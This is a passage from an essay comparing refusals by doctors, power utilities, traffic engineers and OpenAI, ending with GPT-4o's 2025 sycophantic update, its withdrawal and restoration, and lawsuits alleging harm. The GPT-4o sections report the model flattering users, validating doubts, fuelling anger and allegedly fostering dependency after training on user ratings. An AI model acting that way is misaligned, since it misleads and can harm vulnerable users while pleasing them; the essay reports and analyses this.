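Domen, Aabenhus and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of a GP's perception of a patient request for antibiotics*, analysed 4,982 consultations recorded by general practitioners (GPs) in 18 European countries. The GPs thought 12% of the patients had asked for antibiotics. A perceived request multiplied the odds of a prescription by 4.35, after adjusting for how ill the patient seemed, age, fever and several other factors. If a patient had a 20% chance of getting antibiotics without a perceived request, a similar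 patient with one would have a chance of about 52%. The effect was largest for flu-like illness, where a perceived request multiplied the odds by nearly 14, although antibiotics don't work against flu.

The same GPs recorded both the requests and the prescriptions, so a doctor who had prescribed without a good reason may have been more likely to remember a request. Experiments avoid this problem. In *Expectations for antibiotics increase their prescribing*, Sirota, Round and colleagues gave family doctors descriptions of imaginary patients whose expectations of getting antibiotics varied, and found that high expectations could make doctors more willing to prescribe. But according to CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing*, the effect did not appear in one of the cases, a common cold, for which only 12.2% of doctors would have prescribed antibiotics. This fits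 poorly with the flu result, though doctors probably find it easier to refuse an imaginary patient than a real one.

In both cases, doctors thought a bacterial infection was equally likely whatever the patient expected. Doctors who gave in did so without coming to believe that the drug was more likely to help, which is close to what Maskin and Tirole call pandering.

Doctors sometimes perceive demand that isn't there. *Why Do Physicians Prescribe Antibiotics?*, a review of European research, describes a study of paediatricians who, in 24% of cases, thought parents expected antibiotics when the parents said they didn't. In a six-country audit, *Low Request of Antibiotics from Patients with Respiratory Tract Infections*, GPs were to count only explicit demands, and 1.5% of patients made one. A developer that hears mostly from its angriest users could easily overestimate public demand in a similar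 way.

The review also found that GPs in Romania and paediatricians in Italy felt under pressure partly because patients could easily switch to another doctor. Being able to switch protects patients from bad refusals, but it also makes it harder for doctors to refuse when they should.

Explaining a refusal seems to help. In *Danish GPs' Experiences When Managing Patients Presenting to General Practice*, seven GPs said most patients understood once they heard about side effects, resistance and the normal course of the illness. One admitted that when patients keep arguing, "it's easier to just give them something". Seven doctors' impressions of their own patients are weak evidence, though. I.M. Matters (2017), an American doctors' newsletter, reported on a study of 1,319 visits in which clinicians granted 85% of 1,691 requests. Patients in the study tended to be less satisfied after a refusal.

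Giving patients the treatments they want may not make doctors more popular in the long run. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compared groups of patients, each under a different primary care doctor. Groups that received more care of little medical value didn't give better ratings.

### Satisfied patients and mortality

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined whether satisfied patients were also healthier afterwards. It used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, who answered four questions about how well their doctors communicated and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers divided them into quarters by satisfaction, then looked at their use of health care the following year. For 36,428 of them, the researchers also checked death records over an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died.

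After adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care, the most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter, spent about 9% more on health care, and had a 26% higher risk of death (uncertainty range 5% to 53%). Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors might please patients with tests and treatments they didn't need, some of which did harm. This was a guess about the cause, because the survey didn't record what patients had asked for or whether their doctors had agreed.

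Another possibility is that very ill people depend on and appreciate their doctors more. Fenton and colleagues replied that the most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and that the extra risk rose to 44% when they left out the sickest people.

The strongest evidence against their explanation comes from the same survey. In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) found the link in deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but not in deaths that it could have. If satisfied patients were getting worse care, one would expect the link to appear in preventable deaths. Of the five questions, only the one about how much time doctors spent with the patient predicted death, perhaps because doctors spend longer with seriously ill patients.

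Several of the original researchers studied the question again with 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for factors such as age, education and income. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying within the two-year survey than the least satisfied. The link appeared only in women. The researchers took the adjusted result as evidence that satisfied patients hadn't simply been sicker. But people who rate their doctors generously may also rate their own health generously, in which case the adjustment compared them with people who were actually healthier.

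This evidence is too weak to show that pleasing patients causes deaths, but it does suggest that satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring patients' health. Developers face the same problem when they train models on users' ratings.

### The ivermectin lawsuit

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people filed dozens of lawsuits across the US to make hospitals give patients ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, CBS News reported. One led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *Gahl v. Aurora Health Care, Inc.* (2023).

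In October 2021 John Zingsheim, aged 60, was sedated on a ventilator in an Aurora Health Care hospital. His nephew, Allen Gahl, had legal authority to make his medical decisions. Gahl obtained an ivermectin prescription from a retired obstetrician-gynaecologist who had never met Zingsheim, but Aurora refused to follow it. Its chief medical officer said that the FDA hadn't approved the drug for COVID-19, that the high dose prescribed could cause seizures, coma or death, and that giving it would not meet the standard of care.

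Gahl sued, and a judge ordered Aurora to give the drug as prescribed "and thereafter as further ordered by Mr. Gahl", who was not a health professional. The next day the judge changed the order to let Gahl propose a willing doctor. If that doctor met Aurora's usual criteria, the hospital would have to let the doctor in to give the drug. An appeals court suspended the order a day later and reversed it in 2022. It held that Gahl had identified no Wisconsin law that lets patients force a private provider to give treatment it considers below the standard of care.

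The state's supreme court upheld that result in May 2023 by six votes to one, but on a much narrower ground. A judge may issue such an order only if the person asking for it has a reasonable chance of winning the case, and this judge had cited no law under which Gahl could win. The majority said the case was not about whether ivermectin works, and it didn't rule on Gahl's arguments that his power of attorney, the court's inherent authority or an implied contract with the hospital justified the order. In the AMA's *Wisconsin ruling a win for doctors' judgment on ivermectin use*, the president of the Wisconsin Medical Society said the case was about whether a judge can force doctors to violate their ethical principles. The appeals court had come close to answering that question, but the supreme court left it open.

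In dissent, Justice Rebecca Grassl Bradley called Zingsheim "a prisoner of circumstance" because he was too ill to move to another hospital. She pointed out that the second order didn't require anyone at Aurora to give the drug, and that doctors often prescribe approved drugs for unapproved purposes. Zingsheim was in much the same position as Hayek's settlers, who had only one spring left, but the settlers knew that water would help them. The visiting doctor would have given Zingsheim a possibly dangerous dose, and Aurora's staff would then have had to look after him. Zingsheim recovered and went home, but that is very weak evidence about whether ivermectin would have helped.

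Aurora's chief medical officer also said the hospital had withheld the drug "per system policy". Gahl alleged that executives were making such policies without knowing anything about individual patients. If true, this would be a fair complaint, because the AMA wants hospitals to leave room for judgements about each patient. Executives at AI developers almost always make policies this way, since they set them for millions of people they have never met.

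### What developers have and lack

Doctors need a licence, which a regulator can take away, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Doctors also share a standard of care that no single doctor wrote, so a patient or a court can check a refusal against it. AI developers each write their own standards, so two of them can refuse quite different requests without either breaking a rule.

People can sue both doctors and developers for harm, but developers have no shared standard, so a court has much less basis for judging whether one was careless. Doctors may also be liable for withholding a treatment that the standard of care requires, which helps to correct any bias towards refusing, but developers are unlikely to be liable for withholding a model.

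Second opinions are often easier to get from AI than from doctors, since a user can try a competitor's chatbot within a minute of being refused. But a second doctor has to meet the same standard as the first, while a second chatbot may have a lower one. People who keep asking will then find the most permissive company, which may not have the best judgement. This happens in medicine too, as Gahl's retired obstetrician shows. And when only one company has a model, its users can't get a second opinion.

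Developers could still take on some of a doctor's duties without waiting for a licensing system. They could tell customers in advance what they won't supply. The AMA also says that patients should be able to learn of their doctor's conflicts of interest. It says a doctor shouldn't stop needed treatment without enough notice and reasonable help in finding other care, and a developer could give the same notice and help to people who depend on a model it plans to withdraw.

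## Power shutoffs and stop signs

A patient whose doctor refuses a treatment can usually look for another doctor. But most households in northern and central California can get electricity only through wires owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a private company. In October 2019, PG&E repeatedly cut power to customers who wanted it, because it feared its lines would start fires.

### The shutoff PG&E called off

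In early November 2018, forecasters expected gusts of up to 45 miles per hour in a part of northern California that had seen only one rainstorm since May. PG&E opened its emergency centre on 6 November and began warning customers that it might cut their power, according to Insurance Journal's *PG&E Decided Not to Cut Power as Winds Raged Before California Wildfire* (2018). PG&E left the power on because the weather never quite met its criteria for a shutoff.

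The Camp Fire broke out early on 8 November and reached the town of Paradise by 8 a.m. It destroyed nearly the whole town, burned more than 18,000 structures and killed more than 80 people. PG&E later told its regulator that by 1 p.m., five hours after the fire reached Paradise, the winds were easing and it no longer expected to need a shutoff, according to KTVU's *PG&E tells CPUC winds in Butte Co. didn't warrant pre-fire power shutoff*.

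The shutoff might not have prevented the fire anyway. Investigators traced it to a high-voltage transmission line, and PG&E's plan covered only the lower-voltage distribution lines that supply streets and homes. KQED reported that the company was free to shut off transmission lines too but had left them out. It also had little practice, having carried out its first shutoff of this kind only three weeks earlier.

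PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing billions of dollars in fire claims. By that autumn, it had a strong reason to cut power whenever it was in doubt.

### What happened in October 2019

PG&E cut off large parts of its territory three times in just over three weeks, and many customers had no power for nearly a week. These are the company's own figures, from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021):

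| Shutoff | Accounts cut off | Accounts with no advance warning | Medical accounts with no advance warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 October | 735,400 | 22,000 | 600 |
| 23–25 October | 178,800 | 2,100 | 20 |
| 26 October–1 November | 967,700 | 25,900 | 500 |

An account is usually a household or a business, so the shutoffs affected many more people than accounts. The medical accounts belong to customers who have registered as depending on electricity for their health. Some of them lost power for medical devices or for refrigerators that held their medicines, and those who left home to find electricity had to pay for it themselves. The Commission's consumer advocates said two hospitals lost power in all three shutoffs.

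PG&E's warnings sent customers to its website, which failed for most of the first shutoff. The company hadn't tested some of the servers and admitted it hadn't adequately planned for the traffic. In San José, city employees were ready to knock on the doors of medical customers whom PG&E couldn't reach, but the city learned who those customers were only half an hour before the power went off.

PG&E replied that it had missed only about 3% of customers, that it had no contact details for many of them, and that nobody had shown that a missing warning had hurt anyone. The judge who heard the case for the Commission found "significant physical and economic harm" and said PG&E could have done more to get people's contact details. He was also troubled that PG&E had failed to warn thousands of customers in the later shutoffs after making the same mistake in the first.

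In May 2021 he set a penalty of $106 million, minus $86 million that PG&E had already credited to customers' bills. The remaining $20 million, for more bill credits and a backup battery programme, was about 0.1% of the company's authorised annual revenue. The penalty was for how PG&E had carried out the shutoffs, and the case did not cover whether it should have left the power on.

### Why the utility has to prove its case

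California law gives every public utility a duty to serve, which requires it to provide the service necessary for the "safety, health, comfort, and convenience" of its customers and the public. A bookshop can close for the afternoon without giving a reason, but a utility is usually the only one in its territory, and people there have bought refrigerators and breathing machines on the assumption that it will keep supplying power. They are in much the same position as Hayek's settlers, who depended on one spring.

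The same law also lets utilities refuse, because it mentions safety. In 2003 Southern California Edison, which serves much of the area around Los Angeles, cut off power to about 4,000 customers for 26 hours in a district full of dead trees. It didn't have the Commission's explicit permission, but it reasoned that a blackout would do less harm than a fire.

In 2008, San Diego Gas & Electric tried to make shutoffs a regular precaution. It submitted a plan to the California Public Utilities Commission and asked not to be liable for any damage the shutoffs caused. In 2009 the Commission rejected both the plan and the exemption. It listed 15 harms a blackout can do, a list repeated in its *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021). Phones fail, so people can't report fires or receive orders to evacuate. Pumps stop supplying water to firefighters, traffic lights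 go out, and the generators people use instead can start fires. The company had not shown that its plan would prevent more harm than it caused, and the Commission said there was "a strong presumption that power should remain on for public safety reasons." But it accepted that a utility could cut power in an emergency without asking first.

Under this presumption, the utility loses when the evidence is unclear. That seems fair because its customers can't go elsewhere and it holds most of the evidence, such as wind readings and the condition of its lines. The utility only has to show that its decision was reasonable given what it knew, or should have known, at the time, so it may still have acted properly if the forecast winds never arrived.

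### The Commission's conditions

In 2012 the Commission set conditions for San Diego's shutoffs. It applied them to the state's other large private utilities in 2018 and added detailed guidelines in May 2019. The main requirements are these:

- A utility may cut power only as a last resort, after considering alternatives such as clearing dangerous trees or turning off the devices that automatically restore power to a line after a fault.
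- It must warn local officials, emergency services and customers beforehand whenever possible, and tell them when the shutoff should start and how long it should last.
- It must identify people who depend on electricity for medical reasons, and services such as hospitals and water suppliers, so that they get extra help or earlier warning. It must also plan centres where affected residents can get help.
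- Within ten business days of restoring power, it must report what it considered, which alternatives it rejected, and why it thought the benefits outweighed the risks.
- The Commission may then review whether the decision was reasonable, and its staff check whether the utility followed the rules.

The utility still decides when to cut the power. The Commission refused to ban shutoffs at wind speeds below 91 miles per hour, because a line could fall onto dry brush in weaker winds. But the utility now answers to the Commission, which sets what it must consider, whom it must warn and what it must explain afterwards, and can penalise it if it fails to comply.

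This supervision worked less well than the list suggests. The California Public Utilities Commission found in its *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021) that the state's three largest private utilities had all largely failed to weigh the harm to customers before cutting their power. TURN, a consumer group, had asked PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric for their cost-benefit analyses and concluded that they had never done any. A group of local electricity suppliers said PG&E had looked at how many customers would lose power but hadn't tried to estimate how it would affect them. The utilities said they'd had only a few months to prepare after the May 2019 guidelines, but the commission didn't accept this because it had been telling utilities to weigh these harms for a decade.

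A group representing small businesses found that PG&E had left power shutoffs out of its register of risks, because the company counted them as a way of reducing the risk of fire. AI developers could easily make the same mistake by recording a refusal only as a safety measure, which would leave nobody in the company responsible for finding out whom it hurts.

The Commission also admitted in June 2021 that it had never reviewed whether any individual decision to shut off power was reasonable. It had examined how utilities made and carried out these decisions, which is easier to judge than whether a fire would otherwise have started. Utilities must still report shutoffs, and Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event Report* (2026) covers one on 26 July 2026.

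### Who pays for poor maintenance

Critics object that shutoffs make customers suffer for the company's neglect. A utility saves money by not trimming trees or replacing worn parts, and its customers lose power when the wind rises. PG&E is an obvious target for this complaint. In 2020 the Commission imposed penalties of about $2.1 billion on it over the 2017 and 2018 fires. YubaNet reported that one commissioner, Clifford Rechtschaffen, said the devastation caused by PG&E's "misconduct" required a record penalty. A residents' group that took part in the Commission's proceedings called the 2019 shutoffs a "go-to" option rather than a last resort.

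PG&E replies that high winds can blow branches and debris into live lines and damage its equipment, so shutoffs remain "a necessary tool as a last resort." After its first shutoff, in October 2018, crews found 18 cases of wind damage in areas where the power had been off, according to KQED's *PG&E High-Voltage Transmission Lines Not Covered by Fire Safety Shutdown Plan*. Some of those damaged lines might have started fires if the power had been on. San Diego Gas & Electric added that most of the alternatives involve strengthening the lines, which takes much longer than the time available before a storm.

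Both sides can be right. If a badly maintained line is swinging in a gale, the company should switch it off, even if the danger is its own fault. But the company shouldn't profit from having let the line decay. Until 2021 utilities could recover the revenue they lost during shutoffs by charging customers more later, so cutting people off cost them very little. The commissioners barred this for future shutoffs until a utility could show that it had improved how it weighed the harm to the public.

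A refusal is probably better evidence of good motives if the company loses money by it, but PG&E loses little by shutting off power. It estimated that it lost $13.8 million in revenue from the 2019 shutoffs, while a single fire can cost it billions. The Commission also has no power to make utilities compensate customers for lost wages or injuries. So PG&E probably still has a financial reason to cut the power too often.

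### The Eaton Fire

Southern California Edison faced the opposite criticism after the Eaton Fire of January 2025, which killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses in and around Altadena, a suburb of Los Angeles. Los Angeles County (2026) announced in August that an 18-month investigation had found that electricity jumped between conductors on an out-of-service Edison tower.

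The line on that tower had last carried power in 1971, and Edison had kept it in place, expecting to use it again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison is ordered to assess idle lines*. One theory is that live transmission lines nearby induced a current in it. Edison's chief executive thinks we may never know exactly what happened (Stone, 2026, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*). If the theory is right, Edison could have prevented the sparks by switching off the neighbouring lines, or by removing the idle one years earlier.

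Local distribution lines were also live that day. NPR (2025) found that some in Altadena had malfunctioned as early as 11 a.m., and that at least one fire linked to them started hours before the sparks that set off the Eaton Fire. Edison could have cut the power to those lines as well.

More than 32,000 plaintiffs have sued Edison, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). Less than a week before the county's announcement, the company conceded that its equipment had probably started the Eaton fire. In December 2025, state officials ordered it to identify which of its 355 miles of idle transmission lines in high-risk areas were most likely to start fires, and to reduce the danger, removing lines if necessary.

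One terrible fire is not enough to conclude that utilities should always cut the power. People can see the fire that follows when a utility leaves its lines on, but not the one that a shutoff prevented. The reports that utilities file after shutoffs help a little, because they list the damage and hazards that crews found on lines that were off.

### Residents who want a stop sign

Traffic engineers refuse requests in much calmer circumstances. Residents who think cars go too fast down their street often ask the city for an all-way stop, where drivers from every direction must stop at the intersection. Engineers often say no, and they can point to the national Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, which sets out the conditions, called warrants, that normally justify a sign.

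The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) sets out the current rules for all-way stops. An engineer should first study the junction, including how safely it works now and whether an all-way stop would improve it. The engineer then considers the warrants, which are conditions that can justify an all-way stop. A junction of four roads can meet the crash warrant with five crashes in twelve months that an all-way stop could have prevented. The traffic warrant requires an average of at least 300 vehicles an hour on the major road and a combined 200 vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists an hour on the minor road, over the same eight hours of the day. A third warrant covers junctions where drivers can't see far enough, and another covers other factors, which leaves the engineer some room for judgement.

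Residents sometimes ask whether somebody has to be hurt before the city will act. The visibility warrant partly addresses this complaint, because a junction can qualify under it before anyone has crashed there. The complaint would be powerful if crashes were the only warrant.

The engineers mainly argue that the sign wouldn't do what residents want. Guidance from Iowa State University (2019) says that many studies have found stop signs ineffective at reducing speeds between junctions, and the manual says not to use them for that purpose. Too many stop signs may also make drivers careless about them. In studies of driver behavior at stop signs, about half of drivers typically slowed down without fully stopping. The studies covered stop signs in general, so they don't show how much worse drivers behave at unwarranted ones. A companion sheet from Iowa State University (2019) adds that the delay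 makes some drivers impatient, which may cause crashes.

The residents may still be right that the street is dangerous. Like the Texas customers who wanted renewable energy until they learned how much efficiency could do, they may have a good goal but a poor idea of how to reach it. A good engineer would measure traffic speeds and suggest another fix, such as narrowing the road or cutting back a hedge that blocks the view.

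Elected councils sometimes install the sign anyway. The manual only recommends basing the decision on an engineering study, so a council that overrules its engineers may not be breaking any rule. The council also has a better claim than the engineers to decide what risks and delays the town should accept. But a vote can't change how drivers behave. If they roll through the new sign, a child who trusts it may be in more danger than before, while cars still speed up in the middle of the block. Residents of the next street will also want a sign, and the engineers will find it harder to explain why that street can't have one.

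The warrants also have faults. In a proposal that drew on new research, the NCUTCD, a committee that recommends changes to the manual, noted that nobody had used research to re-evaluate some of the manual's traffic and crash numbers since 1971. An engineer who applied the old numbers strictly would have treated every neighbourhood alike, but might have refused some useful signs.

### Rules beforehand and review afterwards

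The Commission rejected a fixed wind speed for shutoffs, while traffic engineers use fixed numbers for stop signs. Both choices make sense. A utility has to decide within hours, and the danger depends on the wind, the dryness of the brush and the condition of the particular line. No short list of numbers could cover every case, so the Commission lets the utility use its judgement and requires it to explain its decision later. Requests for stop signs arrive every month and are similar, and a few weeks' delay seldom matters, so engineers can set the criteria in advance.

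AI developers face both kinds of decision. Millions of people may ask a chatbot for the same kind of thing, and a developer can publish criteria for those requests in advance. A new model with an unexpected and dangerous ability is more like the windstorm that leads to a power shutoff. The developer may have to act before it has a suitable rule, but it can still report promptly on what it knew, what else it considered and whom the refusal would hurt.

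Criteria fixed in advance let people check a refusal against them. They also make it harder for a city engineer to deny a stop sign because the residents are rude, or to approve one because a resident knows the mayor. But this protection depends partly on who can change the criteria. A city engineer can't rewrite the federal manual. AI developers can also set limits for themselves in advance, as Anthropic has done for models it withholds, but a company can rewrite its own limits if they become inconvenient.

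The power shutoffs show what a regulator can add to a company's own criteria. PG&E followed its criteria in 2018, but they didn't cover the line that started the Camp Fire. The next year, PG&E left the harm to its customers out of its calculations, and the Commission could order it to include that harm in future. No AI developer has a utility's general duty to serve, so users who are turned away usually can't make the developer show that refusing did more good than harm.

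## GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o started in April 2025, when it tried to give people more of what they liked and had to withdraw the resulting version within days. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users objected. It removed the model again in February 2026 and did not restore it for the users who wanted it back.

### How users' ratings spoiled the model

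OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company could see the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

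OpenAI says it trains a chatbot by taking a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, training it on examples of good answers, and then using reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

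A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this feedback signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.62. Now suppose a second change favours the flattering answer just as much and also counts for 30%, which leaves 40% for the main signal. The flattering answer then wins by 0.74 to 0.68. A team that tested each change separately would have seen the honest answer win both times and approved both changes.

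OpenAI tested the combined update before launch. Its automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. The results suggested that users liked it. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers, so a test that measured the same thing was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

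Experienced staff who chatted with the model before launch were less happy. Some said it "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good user metrics than to these vague doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI wasn't quite pandering, because it didn't know the popular version was worse. But it was partly to blame for not knowing, because it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while without adding a test for it to its launch process.

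Users rate an answer when they read it, before they have acted on it. If an answer praises a user's business plan and she loses her savings a year later because she trusted that praise, her thumbs-up still counts in the answer's favour. Patient satisfaction is a poor guide to health for much the same reason.

Users had not asked for a sycophantic model either. They had rated single answers, and OpenAI combined those ratings to produce a model that many of them would have rejected if asked. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, also already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI therefore needed very little standing to withdraw the update.

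OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates and consider letting volunteers try some models earlier. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This commits it to acting as a trustee, overruling its users' measured preferences when its experts have good reason to object. Outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI does this because they don't see the experts' objections or the test results.

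### The revolt of August 2025

On Thursday 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, moved ChatGPT's users to it without warning, and removed GPT-4o and several other models from the menu. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit forum filling with complaints almost at once. One post with 10,000 upvotes called the change a "bait-and-switch". By Sunday Altman had said that GPT-4o would return, though Government Technology reports that the reversal came less than 24 hours after the removal. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

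Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people "depended on in their workflows was a mistake." Some users had lost a workflow, but others described a personal loss. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, takes its title from a user's plea. Another user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A third said that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments just after the switch. In these, a Japanese user reported crying all morning, and an English-speaking user complained that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

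A person can know that Rui is software and still have lost something that helped them get through the evening, so it would be unfair to treat all of this as confusion about what a chatbot is. The protesters also wrote about more than attachment. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 of their posts by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, slightly more concerned how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it, and another 10% or so concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Many protesters would presumably have been angry with OpenAI even if GPT-5 had been just as warm.

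Users called the newer models "robotic" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) assessed successive GPT models and found that their empathy had not changed. That doesn't contradict the person who missed Rui, since a new therapist can feel like a stranger even if they are as empathetic as the old one.

The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned may lead its users to oppose its removal. If so, GPT-4o itself created some of the demand for its return, and a developer can't simply take that demand as evidence that the model is good for people. But the same suspicion applies to anything people come to love through experience, including good friends and good novels, so a developer would need separate evidence of harm before dismissing what users said.

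### How many people, and how much harm

In January 2026, OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many people that was. If OpenAI counted free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, the figure understates the model's popularity among people who could.

City AM's *ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people a week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The article puts suicidal thoughts or emotional over-reliance at 0.15%, which on the same basis would be about 1.2 million people. These figures cover all ChatGPT users, not just GPT-4o users. They also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, because with so many users, some will be very ill whatever the chatbot does.

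OpenAI took the 0.07% seriously enough to consult more than 170 mental health experts, yet it considered the 0.1% few enough to disappoint. That is defensible if losing a favourite model is usually much less harmful than psychosis. But then OpenAI can't rely on the small percentage alone, and also has to address how much those users stood to lose.

The most serious allegations are in the lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in the first case of its kind (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They said ChatGPT had isolated him from the people he loved. Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

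The number has grown quickly since then:

- In February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve cases for joint handling and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported this, while the Raine family had opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).
- In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, as Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported. The litigation could last for years.
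- In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and build dependency.
- By 1 December the coordinated group had reached 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

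A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products. The families say that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. Either way, they would have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If his family's allegations are true, retiring the model didn't remove the danger.

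Petitions and lawsuits are poor evidence of how often GPT-4o helped or hurt people, because the signers and plaintiffs aren't a random sample. OpenAI could have learned more from its own records. Between August and February, only paying users could choose GPT-4o. Paying and non-paying users differ in other ways, but OpenAI could have compared how signs of distress changed in each group when it removed or restored the model.

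### Whether OpenAI was right to refuse

Some critics of GPT-4o would say that OpenAI was right to remove it and wrong to restore it in August. By then the company knew that ratings could reward flattery, and it had evidence that GPT-5 was safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 chats posted online, cited by Platformer, found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. And if GPT-4o was too dangerous for free users, it was also too dangerous for subscribers.

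But GPT-5 wasn't very safe in August either. On OpenAI's tests, where a higher score is better, the August version scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health. A version from October scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use. Even so, the safety case for moving people from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was much weaker in August than in October.

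Removing the model overnight carried its own risk, because some users were relying on it while they were depressed or anxious. Restoring it temporarily was therefore reasonable, but OpenAI should have said when access would end. That autumn, OpenAI also used an option short of removal, saying it had begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This let people keep GPT-4o for most purposes, though those who wanted it mainly for comfort may have lost it when they wanted it most.

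Defenders of the users reply that adults had tried the model, knew what it did for them, and were entitled to choose it. Mill would largely agree, because a flattering chatbot is more like his risky bridge than one that is certain to collapse. But his exceptions for children and people too absorbed to judge the risk might cover some users, and the defenders also have to account for possible harm to others. The Daily Journal reported that a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit against OpenAI over a murder and suicide, partly because what OpenAI knew about the risk of harm to others may differ from what it knew about the risk of self-harm.

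A more basic problem with the charge of paternalism is that OpenAI never said it was retiring GPT-4o for its users' own good. In the same announcement, it repeated its principle of "treating adults like adults" and said it was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults, a plan that included erotica. OpenAI could have hidden a paternalistic motive behind a business reason, but its stated policy at the time was to refuse adults less.

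Cost and liability are the remaining possible reasons for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI said that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people use, which suggests that old models take up staff time and computing power. It retired GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 on the same day, though there had been no comparable campaign to save them, so the decision looks routine. The cost argument would have been weaker if enough subscribers had offered to pay the full cost of running GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't publish that cost.

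The evidence that liability concerns drove the retirement is mostly timing. OpenAI announced it on 29 January 2026, the day before a hearing on whether to group the lawsuits. A lawyer would certainly have welcomed the decision. But retiring the model doesn't remove responsibility for earlier harm, and OpenAI kept versions of it available to outside developers. According to VentureBeat, it did plan to end their access to the chat-tuned version that February, so developers rebuilding a companion couldn't necessarily get the same model back.

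Cost best explains the February decision, though liability may also have been a reason. OpenAI was entitled to decide on those grounds, but a refusal that saves money is poor evidence of good motives. Some people may be safer without GPT-4o, but OpenAI can't claim credit for protecting them because it didn't give that as its reason.

### What users were owed

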